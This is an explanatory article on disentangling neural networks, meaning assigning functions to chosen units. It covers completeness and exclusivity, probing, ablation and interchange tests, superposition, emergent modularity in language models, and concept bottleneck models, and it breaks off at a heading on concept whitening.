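# Disentangling neural networks by assigning functions to chosen units

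## What does it mean to disentangle a neural network?

Disentangling a neural network means separating the things it represents or does, so that each has its own identifiable place in the network. A disentangled image classifier might have one unit that responds only to lamps, with no information about lamps anywhere else. Ordinary training seldom produces such a network. It usually spreads information about lamps across many units, each of which also responds to other things. Researchers can search a trained network for structure, or they can change its design or training so that a function ends up in a place they chose beforehand. They do this mostly for practical reasons, because a person can interpret a unit that represents one thing, correct it when it is wrong, or delete it to remove its function.

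A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as an image, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output, for instance one score for each kind of room. A layer is made up of units, or neurons, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and they stay the same from input to input.

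Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on example data. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many batches of examples. This procedure doesn't favour solutions in which each unit represents one thing. If the next layer can detect a lamp from a weighted sum of forty units, the loss is as low as it would be with a single lamp unit.

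A layer with two units represents each input as two activations, which give a point in a plane. With 500 units, the point lies in a space of 500 dimensions. This space is called the layer's latent space, and each axis is the activation of one unit. A concept is any property of the input that a person can name, such as "contains a lamp". It may lie along one axis or along a slanted direction that involves many units. A layer can also store more features than it has units by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

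### All of a concept, and only that concept

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of open problems in building models that people can follow, wrote the goal down as an equation. For a concept c and a neuron "neur" in layer l, they require

Signal(c, neur) = Signal(c, l),

where Signal(c, x) stands for the signal of concept c that passes through x. Their gloss is that all signal about c in the layer passes only through that neuron. They picture a layer for recognising rooms, with one axis each for lamp, bed, nightstand and curtain, so that a person could see that the image counts as a bedroom because it contains a bed and a lamp. Their counterexample is a neuron from an ordinary network that responds strongly to dining tables and also to Greek-style buildings. Researchers call such a unit, which responds to several unrelated concepts, polysemantic.

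The signal is the information about a concept that the network uses, which may cover only part of the concept. Rudin and colleagues advise against simply training a lamp detector inside the network. The task may need only the lamp's light, in which case a unit that also has to recognise its body could lower accuracy.

The definition leaves two things open. First, the survey describes signal only as a measure of similarity and gives no formula. If signal means information (how well one could infer the concept from the unit), a layer satisfies the equation even when a second unit holds a spare copy of the concept, because the first unit still has as much signal as the whole layer. The equation therefore allows a copy that its verbal explanation rules out. Second, on either reading, the equation concerns only c, so a neuron can satisfy it while also carrying signal about curtains, the brightness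 of the room and anything else in the picture.

Completeness and exclusivity are separate requirements. Completeness means that everything the layer or network uses for a function passes through the units responsible for it. Exclusivity means that those units carry nothing except their own function. The equation, read with its accompanying explanation, requires completeness but not exclusivity.

Concept bottleneck models, in which a designated unit has to predict each labelled concept, have the same gap. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training such a model maximises I(z; c), the mutual information between the unit's activation z and its concept c, but does nothing to limit what else z encodes. The unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly. The paper therefore adds the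 condition I(z; x | c) = 0, which means that once the concept's value is known, the activation gives no more information about the input x. This is a strict form of exclusivity. If the concept is only "lamp present or absent", a lamp unit that activates more for a large lamp than for a small one violates it.

Leakage is the usual name for information that ends up in units not meant to carry it, and it spoils the main use of a concept unit. Suppose a person notices that the network has missed a lamp and raises the lamp unit's value by hand. If that unit also carries information about brightness, the person changes that too and cannot tell which change affected the output.

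### Three meanings of one word

Much of the literature calls a representation "disentangled" if its axes match independent factors of variation in the data. In brain scans, these might be the position of a tumour, the shape of the brain and the scanner's settings. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for medical imaging, reports that the field has no widely accepted definition. It cites a formal definition from Higgins and colleagues (2018), which requires the latent space to split into parts such that transforming one part changes only the matching aspect of the data. Applying this definition requires knowing the factors, and *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict version often fits only toy datasets with predefined factors.

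Rudin and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean that a unit matches one concept that a person has named. These concepts can be correlated, as with lamps and nightstands, which tend to appear together, and they do not have to cover everything in the data.

People also call a network disentangled when a block of its parameters holds one capability, such as knowledge of a subject or the command of a language. In this sense, the weights matter more than any single activation. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks, describes one way to look for such a block, by training a mask that covers as many weights as possible while the network keeps its performance on one subset of the data. The weights that remain form a subnetwork specialised in that subset.

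A network can meet one of these standards and fail the others. A layer may have a clean lamp unit even if the earlier weights that compute it also help compute every other concept, and a removable block for chemistry may be full of polysemantic units. Completeness and exclusivity also apply to blocks, with little change. A block is complete if nothing outside it can perform its function, and exclusive if deleting it impairs no other function. A responsibility is the function that a unit or group of units is meant to carry out.

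### Two concepts in two units

A small example makes the differences visible. Take two concepts, a and b, each either present (1) or absent (0), each present in half of the inputs, and independent of each other. A layer has two units, h1 and h2. In an aligned layer, h1 = a and h2 = b. In a rotated layer, h1 = (a + b)/√2 and h2 = (a − b)/√2. In a redundant layer, h1 = a and h2 = b + 0.5a. The four possible inputs give these activations (h1, h2):

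| a, b | Aligned | Rotated | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1, 1.5 |

A later layer can compute a and b exactly from any of the three layers. Suppose it uses weighted sums: a = h1 and b = h2 in the aligned layer; a = (h1 + h2)/√2 and b = (h1 − h2)/√2 in the rotated layer; and a = h1 and b = h2 − 0.5h1 in the redundant layer. Researchers use four main tests of whether a is located in h1. Below, a′ and b′ are the concept values of a second input, and guessing achieves 50% accuracy.

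| Test | Aligned | Rotated | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a from h1 alone | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Decode a from h2 alone | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Set h1 to zero: value read for a | 0 | (a − b)/2 | 0 |
| Set h1 to zero: value read for b | b | (b − a)/2 | b + 0.5a |
| Swap h1: value read for a | a′ | (a + a′ − b + b′)/2 | a′ |
| Swap h1: value read for b | b | (b + b′ − a + a′)/2 | b + 0.5(a − a′) |
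| Remove h1, retrain later layers: best accuracy on a | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Remove h1, retrain later layers: best accuracy on b | 100% | 75% | 100% |

**Decoding.** To decode a concept, a researcher trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict it from the activation. In the rotated layer, h1 determines whether concept a is present when both concepts are absent or both are present, but the probe has to guess when only one is present, so its accuracy is 75%. In the redundant layer, a probe on h1 is perfect, and a researcher who tested only h1 would mistake the layer for the aligned one. But h2 has a different value for each of the four inputs, so it also fully determines a. As h2 rises through 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a alternates between absent and present. A probe with only one threshold cannot separate these cases, so it reaches only 75% and would wrongly suggest that h2 holds only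 part of the information about a. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes measuring how the error falls as the probe becomes more powerful, which separates how much information a layer holds from how easily it can be used.

A copy can also be spread across several units so that it can't be detected from any one of them. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, describe a layer with one aligned group of units and a second group that is a rotated version of the first. Each unit in the second group may carry little information about a factor, even though the group as a whole carries all of it. They therefore compare a unit with all the remaining units taken together. This splits the information about a factor into a part unique to the unit, a part unique to the rest, a redundant part found in both, and a complementary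 part available only when the two are combined. In the aligned layer, the one bit of information about concept a is unique to h1. In the redundant layer, h1 and h2 each carry that same bit, so the unique part is zero, although concept a can still be decoded from h1 without error.

The redundant layer fails in two ways. Unit h1 is exclusive, since it carries only a, but some of the information about a is outside h1. Unit h2 is the only unit that carries b, but it is not exclusive, because it also carries other information.

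Common disentanglement scores sometimes penalize the wrong unit. Eastwood and colleagues build on a scheme that fits a probe for each factor and records how much each unit contributes to each prediction. A unit's disentanglement score is D = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of its contributions across the factors, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. A completeness score does the same for each factor across the units. The scores are correct for the rotated layer, where every unit contributes equally to both concepts and D is 0, even though a linear probe recovers both concepts fully. For the redundant layer, applying the formula to a linear probe, with the units scaled to equal variance, gives D = 1.00 for the mixed unit, h2, and only 0.21 for the pure unit, h1. This happens because the probe needs h1 to subtract a from h2 when predicting b, which counts as a contribution of h1 to b.

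Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, tested such scores on codes they built by hand with known faults. One code copied three factors into several of its parts. It scored a perfect 1.00 on D but only 0.59 on completeness, so reporting D alone would have hidden the copies. Another code maps every input to the same value. It mixes no factors, but it is useless because it carries no information about the input. A separation score therefore means little without a check that the information is present.

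**Ablation.** Decoding shows that a unit contains information, but not whether the network uses it. Ablation, which means switching off a unit, usually by setting it to zero, gives evidence about use. In an example from Räuker and colleagues, ablating a neuron that robustly and uniquely detects dogs should worsen the network's performance on dogs. In the aligned layer, ablating h1 removes a and leaves b untouched. In the redundant layer, it also removes a, but only because the later layer doesn't read a from h2. The reading of b is also off by half whenever a is present, although h1 never contained any b. Ablation measures what the present later layers do with a unit. It is a poor measure of what the unit contains, and a worse one of what the rest of the layer could do without it. Räuker and colleagues add that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others are disturbed at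 the same time.

Setting a unit to zero may also give it a value that it never has on real inputs. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the unit's activation from a second input and inserting it while the network processes the first. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this operation in a benchmark for language models. A model receives "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces one feature of its internal state with the value it has for a sentence about Tokyo. If the output becomes "Asia", the feature carries the continent. If the same replacement leaves the completion of "People in Paris speak" as "French", the feature does not carry the language. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new value, the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of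 the two. In the toy example, swapping h1 in the redundant layer gives a the correct new value but disturbs b whenever the two inputs differ in a. In the rotated layer, swapping h1 between "only a" and "only b" has no effect because h1 has the same value for both.

Related concepts can lower a model's Iso score even when nothing is entangled in any objectionable sense. For example, Huang and colleagues note that a city's country entails its continent. A model that stored the country and derived the continent from it would lose Iso points when the country changed. They accept that two attributes may not be fully separable in a given model, and treat this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

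Swaps don't have to follow the axes of individual units. In the rotated layer, the direction halfway between h1 and h2 carries a and nothing else, so swapping only the component along that direction passes both parts of the test. Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Meta's language model Llama2-7B, and the best one learned such directions while training on several attributes at once. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, repeats the swap test on Google's Gemma-2 2B. Swapping the full activation vector fails to isolate a city's country, while a learned alignment isolates it with high accuracy in the middle layers. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the same scores to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. These results suggest that ordinarily trained language models are more like the rotated layer than the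 aligned one, at least for facts about things like cities and people. The attributes can be partly separated, along directions that someone has to find after training.

**Retraining.** In the last test, a researcher ablates h1, trains the network on a again, and records how quickly the function comes back. If only the later layers can change, the result depends on what h2 holds. In the aligned layer, performance on a stays at chance however long training lasts, whereas in the redundant layer a returns in full once the later layers learn to read h2, which takes more than a single threshold. If the earlier layers can also change, a can return even in the aligned case because the input still contains it, so only the speed of recovery is informative. That speed can be compared with how quickly a network that never learned a can acquire it. If the function comes back much faster, it was probably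 still there in some form. This test matters most when the goal is to remove a function, because an ablation that looks successful may have disabled one part of the network that reads a copy of the function while leaving the copy in place.

### Inductive bias and constraints

The rotated layer loses no information, so the ordinary loss does not favor the aligned one. More data does not help either. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Locatello and co-workers that learning disentangled representations without supervision or further assumptions is impossible, because infinitely many models could have produced the same observations. For example, if two independent factors have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, rotating them gives new axes that are also independent and have exactly the same distribution.

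When several solutions fit the data equally well, something other than the data has to determine which one training finds. An inductive bias is anything in the architecture or training procedure that makes some of these solutions more likely than others. A constraint is a more definite, deliberate bias, a restriction that training must obey or is penalised for breaking. Rudin and colleagues combine both forms in one problem, which is to minimise the average loss plus a constant times an interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint. The constant sets how much accuracy one will give up for a lower penalty. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish such built-in structure from later analysis by whether the interpretable part is used in the computation, so that changing it directly changes the output.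 They also warn of an "alignment tax", because units tied to human concepts may have less capacity for everything else.

Constraints can act in four places.

The architecture determines which units exist and how information can flow between them. If the output depends only on the concept units, completeness is guaranteed by construction with respect to the output. Exclusivity may still fail. When the named concepts are not enough for the task, which Almudévar and colleagues note is typical of real data, training can lower the loss by leaking the missing information into the concept units. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid designs that add a side channel for this information. The side channel reduces the need to put it in the concept units, but also gives concepts a second path to the output, so completeness is no longer guaranteed.

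The loss can include terms that reward or penalise units for containing particular information. The obvious choice, a term for predicting a concept from its unit, is weak because a network may classify every concept correctly while the concept units remain correlated, as Rudin and colleagues stress. They point to alternatives such as concept whitening, which decorrelates the axes of the latent space and aligns them with labelled concepts. Almudévar and colleagues target exclusivity directly. They add a term that compares a unit's activation with the value expected from the concept label alone. Any other information in the unit makes the activation harder to predict and raises the loss.

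A constraint on the gradient restricts learning without changing how the network calculates its output. In gradient routing, for example, masks determine which weights a given training example can change.

Finally, a network can be disentangled through its connections. Fixing a weight at zero removes a connection, and if no path leads from b to h1, then h1 cannot carry b. But having few connections is not enough to give each unit a clear function. Räuker and colleagues cite one study that found individual neurons were no more interpretable in networks with most weights removed, and another that found no evidence that sparse attention improved interpretability.

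## How does enforced separation differ from separation that emerges in training?

In enforced separation, researchers choose a function and use a constraint to put it in a particular part of the network. Emergent separation is whatever division of labour ordinary training produces, and researchers have to look for it afterwards. The difference matters because there are two general reasons to doubt that ordinary training reliably gives each function its own units. Experiments now give some idea of how close it comes.

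### What the loss leaves open

One reason is that the loss measures only outputs. A network can rotate any layer, as in the two-concept example, and still produce the same outputs if its next step undoes the rotation.

The other reason is a shortage of units. Thousands of features may be useful in a layer with only a few hundred units. The usual account of what happens then is superposition, which *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) credits to Elhage and co-workers' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In a layer with n units, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent every feature with its own direction, with some interference between features.

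Two units can represent three features accurately if no more than one feature is present at a time. In a simple example, each feature is 0 or 1 and has a direction of length 1 in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, the next layer projects the activations onto that feature's direction and turns negative results into zero. If one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become 0, so all three are correct. If two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0.

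Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. Superposition then has an expected squared error, summed over the three features, of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a unit each and always guessing the average, p, for the third has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Rare features are seldom present together, so superposition has the lower error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, its error is about a twelfth of the alternative's.

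Rotation cannot give each feature in this layer its own unit, because the layer has three features and only two units. Enforcing one feature per unit therefore requires dropping features or adding units. Ordinary training avoids this by letting a unit carry more than one feature.

### Some alignment appears anyway

An early experiment showed that training does not ignore the axes in practice, which neither argument rules out. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examined the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, after training on photographs of places. It compared the image regions where each of the layer's 256 units was most active with regions that people had labelled with objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two sets, divided by their combined area, exceeded 0.04. The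 researchers then applied a random rotation to the layer and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the network classifies exactly as well when the next step undoes the rotation. Smaller rotations destroyed fewer detectors.

So the units of this network were special directions. This is plausibly because the function that turns negative sums into zero acts on each unit separately, which gives the axes a role during training that other directions lack. But the units aligned only loosely with concepts. Bau and colleagues required an overlap of only 0.04 and kept only the best label for a unit that detected several concepts. Their count therefore doesn't measure whether a unit detects only one concept or whether it detects all of that concept.

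Another approach is to study a network's connections instead of the concepts it represents. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, calls a network clusterable if its units fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. He found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, and often more clusterable than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions, so the sizes of the weights alone do not explain the result. To test whether the groups have a function, he measured how much the network's performance depends on each one and how consistently its units respond to the same features of the input. Many groups passed these tests, but some did not. Weak connections between groups limit how much information passes between them but do not block it, and two groups can still perform the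 same function.

### Cognitive domains in large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models divide their work as the human brain does. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. For example, the next word should be "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table".

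For every unit they computed

score = (z − z′) × ∂m/∂z,

where z and z′ are the unit's activations on the original and the altered prompt, and m is the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. A unit scores highly if it reacts to the detail and the answer depends on it. The product approximates the effect of an interchange intervention on that unit, without the cost of running one for each of a million or more units.

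Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of units for each task, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. They compared tasks by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the sets are the same size, this means that two tasks shared roughly 23% of their top units within a domain and 6% across domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

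Next they took the top units for one task and, while the model performed a second task, set those units to the values they would have had on the second task's altered prompt. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the units | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
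| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The language units are close to exclusive, at least on these tasks, and the other units are less so. Completeness is more doubtful. The experiment cannot measure it directly because it never tests a task's own units on that task. But accuracy in each domain started at 81 to 85%, so a loss of 7.9 points leaves most of the performance on one social task intact when the units for another are disrupted. The domains look more like groups of related tasks than single modules that each task depends on.

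Similar wording could account for some of the overlap. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks share one prompt template. Han and colleagues reply that GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that cannot do the reasoning tasks, separates language from everything else but does not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If wording alone were responsible, GPT-2 should separate those too. They also report that overlap between units carries information beyond how similar the prompts are in meaning.

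The objection is still worth taking seriously, because some overlap exists before a network has learned anything. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, from scratch and repeated the attribution at every step for 14 tasks. They kept the top 1% of units for each task, 983 in all, and measured the fraction that two tasks shared. Two of the tasks tested agreement between a determiner and a noun, one with regular nouns ("those boys") and one with irregular nouns ("those axes"). At step 0, with random weights, these two already shared 15.3% of their top units, evidently because a random network routes similar inputs through similar units. That was 3.6 times the baseline of 4.2%, which Li and Li took from the overlap of each task with a third version that puts an adjective before the noun.

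Training then increased the overlap in two jumps. In one run, it rose by 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15.4 points at step 80, which brought it above half. A second run jumped at steps 23 to 25 and again at steps 74 to 75. The set of shared units changed as it grew. In the first run, 165 units were in the set at both step 24 and step 80, while 240 had dropped out by step 80 and 353 had joined. Tasks on physical and social reasoning showed no such jumps, and the model was not yet improving at them.

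Both jumps happen within the first hundred steps and involve one pair of very similar tasks, so we may not learn much from them about how whole domains form. But they are relevant to predicting where a function will settle. A researcher who marked the shared units at step 24 as the place for noun agreement would have been wrong about most of them by step 80.

### Functions that a probe can read but nobody can remove

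A function may be easy to decode from a network and still have no separate units that could be removed. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, tested this on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each unit, they measured the average size of its activation on text from four domains, then divided each average by the sum of the four to get that domain's share. A unit equally active in all four domains has a share of 0.25 for each. They did this once with academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and once with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

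For academic subjects, none of the 939,008 units in the three models had a share above 0.60. A linear probe could still identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy. On average, setting a subject's most selective units to zero did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others.

The results for languages and code were very different. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of units had a share above 0.60, and the sets for different domains hardly overlapped. Zeroing the 2% of units most selective for a domain raised the model's loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, after subtracting the effect of zeroing a random 2%. Even an increase of 1.82 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a sixth of the probability it would otherwise have. The average effect on the other three domains was close to zero.

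This apparent exclusivity does not hold outside the four domains. Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English. Zeroing the code units lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random units did. Deleting those units to remove the ability to program would therefore also have damaged arithmetic reasoning, and a damage table limited to the four domains would not have shown this. The 2% sets are also incomplete. On average, they account for 72% of the largest damage that any mask produced, although the paper's list of contributions gives about 94%.

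Armstrong and colleagues argue that separable units form only where the training data was divided at the level of tokens. Chinese text and code use largely different tokens, so training on one leaves many of the weights used for the other unchanged. Biology and physics questions share English words, so they update the same weights. The explanation fits the results, but the evidence comes from models that had already been trained, not from an experiment that varied the training data.

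Han and colleagues' findings seem to contradict it, since their physical and social tasks are both in English and still rely on largely different units. However, Armstrong and colleagues ranked units by how active they were, whereas Han and colleagues ranked them by how much the answer depended on them. A unit could be equally active on questions about biology and law yet affect only the answers about biology, and its activation shares would not reveal this. The models in the 46-task study are also larger, and an academic subject draws on several kinds of reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues' null result is strong evidence that the models they tested have no units that are active almost exclusively for one subject, but weaker evidence that no unit affects the answers in only one subject.

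### Separation along directions

Two functions can also be separate when no unit specialises in either. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a matrix Q that turns a layer's activations h into z = Qh, so that one block of z serves function A, another serves function B and a third, the residual, holds everything else. They consider three kinds of Q, each more general than the last. A permutation only reorders the units, so it succeeds if different units already carry the two functions. A rotation can also find directions at right angles that combine several units. A general invertible matrix can find directions at other angles too.

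To test a split, they remove each block in turn and measure the effect on both functions. Their index subtracts the larger of the two unintended losses of accuracy from the smaller of the two intended losses, and sets negative results to zero. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. In networks whose units use tanh, a function with values between −1 and 1, assigning whole units to tasks gave an index of 0.00 for two unrelated tasks. A learned permutation raised it to 0.08, a rotation to 0.37 and a general matrix to 0.47. In networks with softplus, whose values are always positive, assigning whole units gave 0.59.

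A flexible enough matrix might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues checked this with another set of networks, which had to report either the direction of motion or the colour of a stimulus. General matrices fitted to the true tasks gave an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for matrices fitted to shuffled answers and almost 0 for random matrices that stretch space to the same degree. Among the 11 tasks, no matrix could separate pairs that share a computation. The motion and colour networks also show what the separated blocks leave out:

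| Removed block | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Without the motion block, the network's accuracy on motion is barely above the 50% it would get by guessing between the two possible answers, while its accuracy on colour falls by only 3.6 points. The blocks are therefore close to exclusive. But removing the residual lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the blocks are not complete, and each task also uses something outside its own block.

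The evidence for larger models is thinner. Saha and colleagues separated content from style in image classifiers and grammar from meaning in language models, then tested the split by looking up each input's nearest neighbours in each block. For the image model Swin-Base, neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share the input's style as neighbours in the content block. With a permutation, the ratio was 1.1. Finding neighbours is a form of decoding and doesn't test whether the model uses that information, although their abstract describes these results as ablation. In the motion and colour networks, removing the single direction that best predicted each variable barely affected behaviour, changing accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

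### Decomposition after training

Saha and colleagues' matrix rearranges a trained network's activations for two functions that a researcher has named. Other methods divide the activations without naming any function first. The simplest sorts the units into groups. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, assign every unit and every input sample to exactly one module, favouring strong activation within modules and modules of similar size. Their algorithm returns as many modules as the user requests, whatever the network, so researchers need to test a module by ablation before treating it as evidence of separate functions. Sorting also cannot undo superposition, because it assigns each unit to a single module.

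Sparse autoencoders address superposition by using more features than the layer has units. In the basic design, the autoencoder takes the layer's activations h, computes feature activations s = ReLU(Eh + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and reconstructs h as ĥ = Ds + c. Training finds E, D, b and c by minimising the reconstruction error |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, so that only a few features are active at a time. In the three-feature example above, an autoencoder could assign one feature to each of the three directions. The reconstruction is rarely exact, and a model that runs on ĥ instead of h may perform worse. According to Bağcı and colleagues, repeated training runs of the basic version produce different features.

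DUNE, the method Bağcı and colleagues propose for image models, avoids the reconstruction error by splitting units instead of approximating them. It collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and, for each input, multiplies every incoming weight by the activation arriving along it. The products show which earlier units were responsible. If dogs and violins activate the same unit through different earlier units, these lists of products form two clusters. DUNE then replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster and divides the incoming weights among them. Suppose the original weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, and the first connection matters mainly for dogs, the second mainly for violins and the third for neither in particular. The dog subunit gets the weights 2, 0 and 0.25, and the violin subunit gets 0, 1 and 0.25. Because the two sets add up to the original weights, the subunits' sums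 add up to the original sum for every input, and the network's output stays exactly the same.

That guarantee covers only the output. The violin subunit still receives a quarter-strength signal from the third connection, so it may also respond to whatever that connection carries. Even after one unit is split, other units in the layer may carry information about violins, so deleting the violin subunit may not stop the network from recognising violins.

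### The three approaches compared

| | Enforced separation | Emergent separation | Decomposition after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the function? | Researchers, before or during training | Training; researchers choose only what to test for | Usually the method, from patterns in activations or weights; people name the results |
| Is its location known in advance? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the original network change? | Yes, in its design or training | No | A sparse autoencoder leaves it alone unless its reconstruction replaces the layer; DUNE rewrites the layer but keeps the output |
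| What can researchers guarantee? | Whatever the constraint makes impossible, such as information passing along a missing connection | Nothing in advance; they can only measure each trained model | With DUNE, identical output; with sparse autoencoders, no exact reconstruction; with neither, completeness or exclusivity |

Some methods fall between the first two columns because they encourage separation but leave training to choose the functions. Filan, for example, developed a penalty that rewards clusterable weights and a way of initialising a network so that it starts out clusterable. The choice of activation function can also encourage separation. In Saha and colleagues' networks, 74% of units specialised in one of the two unrelated tasks with softplus, compared with 30% with tanh, although no unit had been assigned a task. Limits on activity and weight-sparse transformers, which have few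 connections, work in a similar way. All of these methods should produce more separation than ordinary training, but researchers still have to find out afterwards what each unit or group does.

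## How can units be tied to labelled concepts?

If people have labelled which training images contain a lamp, researchers can choose one unit to represent lamps and penalise the network whenever that unit's output doesn't match the labels. Two methods from 2020 tie units to labelled concepts in different ways. A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction using only the labelled units. Concept whitening keeps the rest of the layer and rotates its axes until some of them line up with the labelled concepts.

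### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) divide a network into two functions. The first, g, turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept. The second, f, turns those numbers into the prediction, so the output is f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, they resize one of its layers to k units and add a loss that compares each unit with the label for its concept.

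They train the two functions in three ways. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the right answers, using the true concept values as its input. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions. Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c),

where L_Y is the loss on the right answer y, L_C is the loss on the concept labels c, summed over the concepts, and λ is the weight given to the concepts. With λ close to 0 this is ordinary training, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

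Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The table gives the root-mean-square error for X-rays and the percentage of wrong answers for birds. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

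| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not worsen performance on the X-rays. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched the ordinary network trained on all of them. The X-rays are a favourable case, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods.

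Concepts can also make a model less dependent on accidental patterns. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so the concept units were trained on it against several backgrounds.

The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she changes that unit's value and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by inserting the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections were harder to set in the bird model, because f read unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and no particular score means "present". Koh and colleagues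 therefore used the 95th percentile of the unit's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic, since people make mistakes about concepts such as wing colour.

Correction helped most after independent training, in which f had learned from true concept values. On the X-rays, replacing the concepts predicted by a joint model with λ = 0.01 with the true ones made the model slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when f was linear, even though accuracy before correction was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. A model's accuracy on the task and the concepts is therefore a poor guide to whether corrections will work.

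### Concept whitening

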